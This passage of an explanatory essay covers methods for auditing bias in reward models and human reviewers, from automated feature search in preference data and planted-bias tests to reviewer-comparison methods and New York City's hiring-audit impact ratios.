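*UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for surface features in sets of preferences. It rediscovered several known patterns without any prompting, but none of its 95 candidates held up on one set about following precise instructions. That set may contain no such pattern, or it may contain one that the program cannot express.

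One way to test a search method is to plant biases and count how many it finds. Wang and colleagues added artificial preferences for three features, such as opening with "Sure" or "Certainly". Their method proposed the right feature most often when some sampled answers had it and others didn't, and did poorly when the feature was very rare or nearly universal. Later rounds of variation can still reach features that no sample contained. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared language models before and after training, using the scores that each gave to possible next words in ordinary text. One untargeted pass found words related to just over a third of the planted biases. The paper also mentions earlier exercises built around 52 hidden reward-model biases, in which some human teams failed after tens of hours of work.

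For real biases nobody knows the total, but the search itself provides a clue. If most of the features proposed in the latest round are repeats, few are probably left to find. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, turn this into an estimate. Let G be the improvement in prediction from the latest round, and μ the share of that round's proposals that were new. The features still missing should then add no more than about

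G × μ / (1 − μ).

If the last round of the search added 1 point and a fifth of its proposals were new, the features not yet found should add at most 0.25 points. This limit assumes that searches find the important features first, and it covers only the kinds of feature that the search could propose.

Even a complete list of a predictor's features may not explain the predictor. Spangher and colleagues collected real decisions about 2.8 million texts, including which papers a conference accepted and which patents an examiner granted. For each task, they compared a model that read the whole text with one that used only written criteria. For paper acceptance, the criteria accounted for 61% of the full model's advantage over guessing. The other 39% came from patterns that neither the researchers' searches nor the language models that applied the criteria had captured in words. An auditor who reads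 a list of features should expect a similar remainder, which could contain good judgement, bias or both.

Searching for features will not uncover a reviewer's blind spot either, because a fault that never affected the reviewer's decisions doesn't affect the scores.

### Deciding whether a feature is a bias

All these searches return features that a predictor relies on, including many that it should rely on. Someone has to compare each feature with the target preference to identify the biases.

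Movva and colleagues found that in one collection, mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. After reading the examples, they concluded that annotators disliked the topic because it had nothing to do with the question. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. If so, the annotators' choices were sensible, but a reward model trained on them could learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

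The refusals on LMArena are a different case, since many visitors apparently did want the harmful content. If the target is what visitors want, the votes are correct. Reversing them makes sense only for a developer whose target also includes safety.

The same argument applies to some of the biases on Wang and colleagues' list. One was a preference for answers that suggest seeing a mental health professional when a user seeks support for a conspiracy theory and seems distressed by it. The judge counted the suggestion against an answer, but many people would want a chatbot to make it. The law settles more of the question for the courtroom judges, because grooming should count only if it indicates risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan checked whether differences in risk explained the effect of the face and tentatively concluded that the effect was probably error.

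Spangher and colleagues tried to sort features systematically, using three kinds of test. A channel test looks for information that doesn't come from the writing, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. One such test scrambles the text and checks whether the model can still predict the decision. A path test checks whether a feature matters only because it occurs alongside something else. If horror prompts attract both first-person stories and more votes, first-person writing will seem to win votes until the researchers compare stories within one genre. In the third test, a language model judges whether the feature reflects the quality of the work or only how somebody selected or recorded it.

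The tests caught every signal that the researchers planted, such as a footnote mark added to 55% of successful jokes and 15% of the others. Planted marks are easy cases because nobody would argue that a footnote makes a joke funnier. Topic is harder to judge because a conference may favour papers on a fashionable subject either because its members want to read about it or because reviewers mistake fashion for quality, and the decisions look identical either way. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that removing the influence of length, topic or genre changes what the model predicts. With topic removed, the model predicts which paper people would choose among papers on the same topic, so it is the wrong model for a conference that cares about topic.

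An auditor can show an altered pair to whoever is responsible for the target preference and ask whether the difference should affect the decision. At the software company, a manager might accept that requests from outside addresses deserve more caution, or might say that the address should make no difference. The 18-point change in the score is a bias only if the address should make no difference.

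### Comparing reviewers who get similar cases

If requests are assigned to reviewers at random, each reviewer gets a similar mix. Differences in later outcomes must then come from the reviewers, so an auditor can find mistakes without choosing in advance which feature to check.

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the contraction method in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to compare a strict reviewer with a predictor, using the outcomes of requests that a lenient colleague approved. Suppose two reviewers at the software company each receive 1,000 requests at random. The lenient one approves 900 and the strict one 700. The auditor ranks the lenient reviewer's 900 approvals by the predictor's score and drops the lowest 200, which leaves as many approvals as the strict reviewer made. The company knows how all 700 turned out.

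| Who decides | Approved out of 1,000 | Approvals that went badly |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer | 900 | 90 |
| Strict reviewer | 700 | 56 |
| Predictor, dropping 200 of the lenient reviewer's approvals | 700 | 35 |

At the same approval rate, the predictor approves 21 fewer bad requests in 1,000 than the strict reviewer, with a margin of error of about 18. The strict reviewer is therefore probably refusing the wrong requests, and the auditor can examine those that this reviewer refuses and the predictor would approve. The comparison slightly favors the predictor because the 100 requests that the lenient reviewer refused stay refused, so the predictor benefits from whatever that reviewer learned on the phone.

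Contraction can only make a lenient reviewer's decisions stricter, so an auditor needs further assumptions to draw conclusions about requests that nobody approved. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) analyse what those assumptions must be in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. In the example, the lenient reviewer approved 200 more requests than the strict one and had 34 more bad outcomes, a ratio of 17%. This equals the share of all requests that are bad if leniency raises the chance of approval equally for good and bad requests, here by 20 points. But leniency probably helps borderline requests most and hopeless ones hardly at all, in which case the 17% would mainly describe the borderline ones. Chen and colleagues consider such assumptions too strong for many settings and also work out what follows without them. The lenient reviewer's record alone shows that between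 90 and 190 of the 1,000 requests are bad, depending on how many of the 100 refused requests were bad.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, tests whether any single standard could explain a reviewer's decisions. Suppose the reviewer estimates each request's risk correctly, using phone calls and anything else, and approves it if the risk is below c. Then for any two kinds of request, A and B,

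share of approved A requests that go badly ≤ c ≤ share of refused B requests that would have gone badly.

Private information cannot break this rule, because it only helps the reviewer sort requests onto the correct side of c. If the record breaks the rule, the reviewer is misjudging risk or applying different standards to the two kinds.

Suppose the strict reviewer approves 900 of 1,000 requests to read data, and 12% of those approved go badly. The same reviewer approves 600 of 1,000 requests to run scripts, and 10 of those go badly. The lenient colleague approves 980 of 1,000 similar script requests, and 20 of those go badly. Even if all 20 requests the colleague refused would also have gone badly, at most 40 in 1,000 script requests are bad. At most 30 of the strict reviewer's 400 script refusals, or 7.5%, would then have gone badly. The strict reviewer is accepting a 12% risk on requests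 to read data while refusing script requests with an average risk of 7.5% or less.

Rambachan applied the test to New York City's bail judges and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The true figure could be higher, because the test finds a mistake only when the limits on the unseen outcomes are narrow enough. The test also requires an assumption about preferences, that the two kinds of case differ only in risk. If a bad script does ten times as much damage as a bad read, the company's reviewer is right to be stricter with scripts.

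All of these comparisons assume that reviewers receive similar requests. If a manager sends difficult requests to the strict reviewer, that reviewer's approvals will go badly more often for reasons unrelated to skill. An auditor can check whether the recorded features of requests are similar across reviewers, but can't check the unrecorded ones. The comparisons also assume that reviewers affect outcomes only by approving or refusing. A lenient reviewer who warns people to be careful with the data may prevent some leaks. And if every reviewer refuses a certain kind of request, there are no outcomes to compare.

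### What New York City's hiring audits measure

New York City requires a much simpler audit. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of them, the auditor calculates

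impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often.

The software company's reviewer, who approves 70% of contractors and 90% of employees, would have an impact ratio of 0.78 for contractors. The law sets no minimum ratio, though federal agencies have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level. The law also doesn't require auditors to examine age or disability, two of the grounds in the Workday lawsuit.

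Compliance has been poor. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors had found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

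Even a perfectly enforced impact ratio would not show whether a tool's choices match its users' preferences. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and we compare the choices of three imaginary tools with those recruiters would make after careful thought.

| Tool | Careful recruiters would interview | Tool selects | Impact ratio for women | Selected women whom recruiters would interview |
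|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the recruiters for everyone | 300 men, 300 women | 300 men, 300 women | 1.00 | 300 of 300 |
| Matches them for men, picks women at random | 300 men, 300 women | 300 men, 300 women | 1.00 | 90 of 300 |
| Matches them for everyone | 300 men, 210 women | 300 men, 210 women | 0.70 | 210 of 210 |

The second tool has a perfect ratio but is useless for judging women, and 210 of the women who deserved an interview don't get one. The third has a poor ratio but agrees with the recruiters every time.

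That agreement doesn't make the third tool fair, since careful recruiters can still be biased. The impact ratio would at least show the gap, because calculating it doesn't require assuming that the recruiters are right about who deserves an interview.
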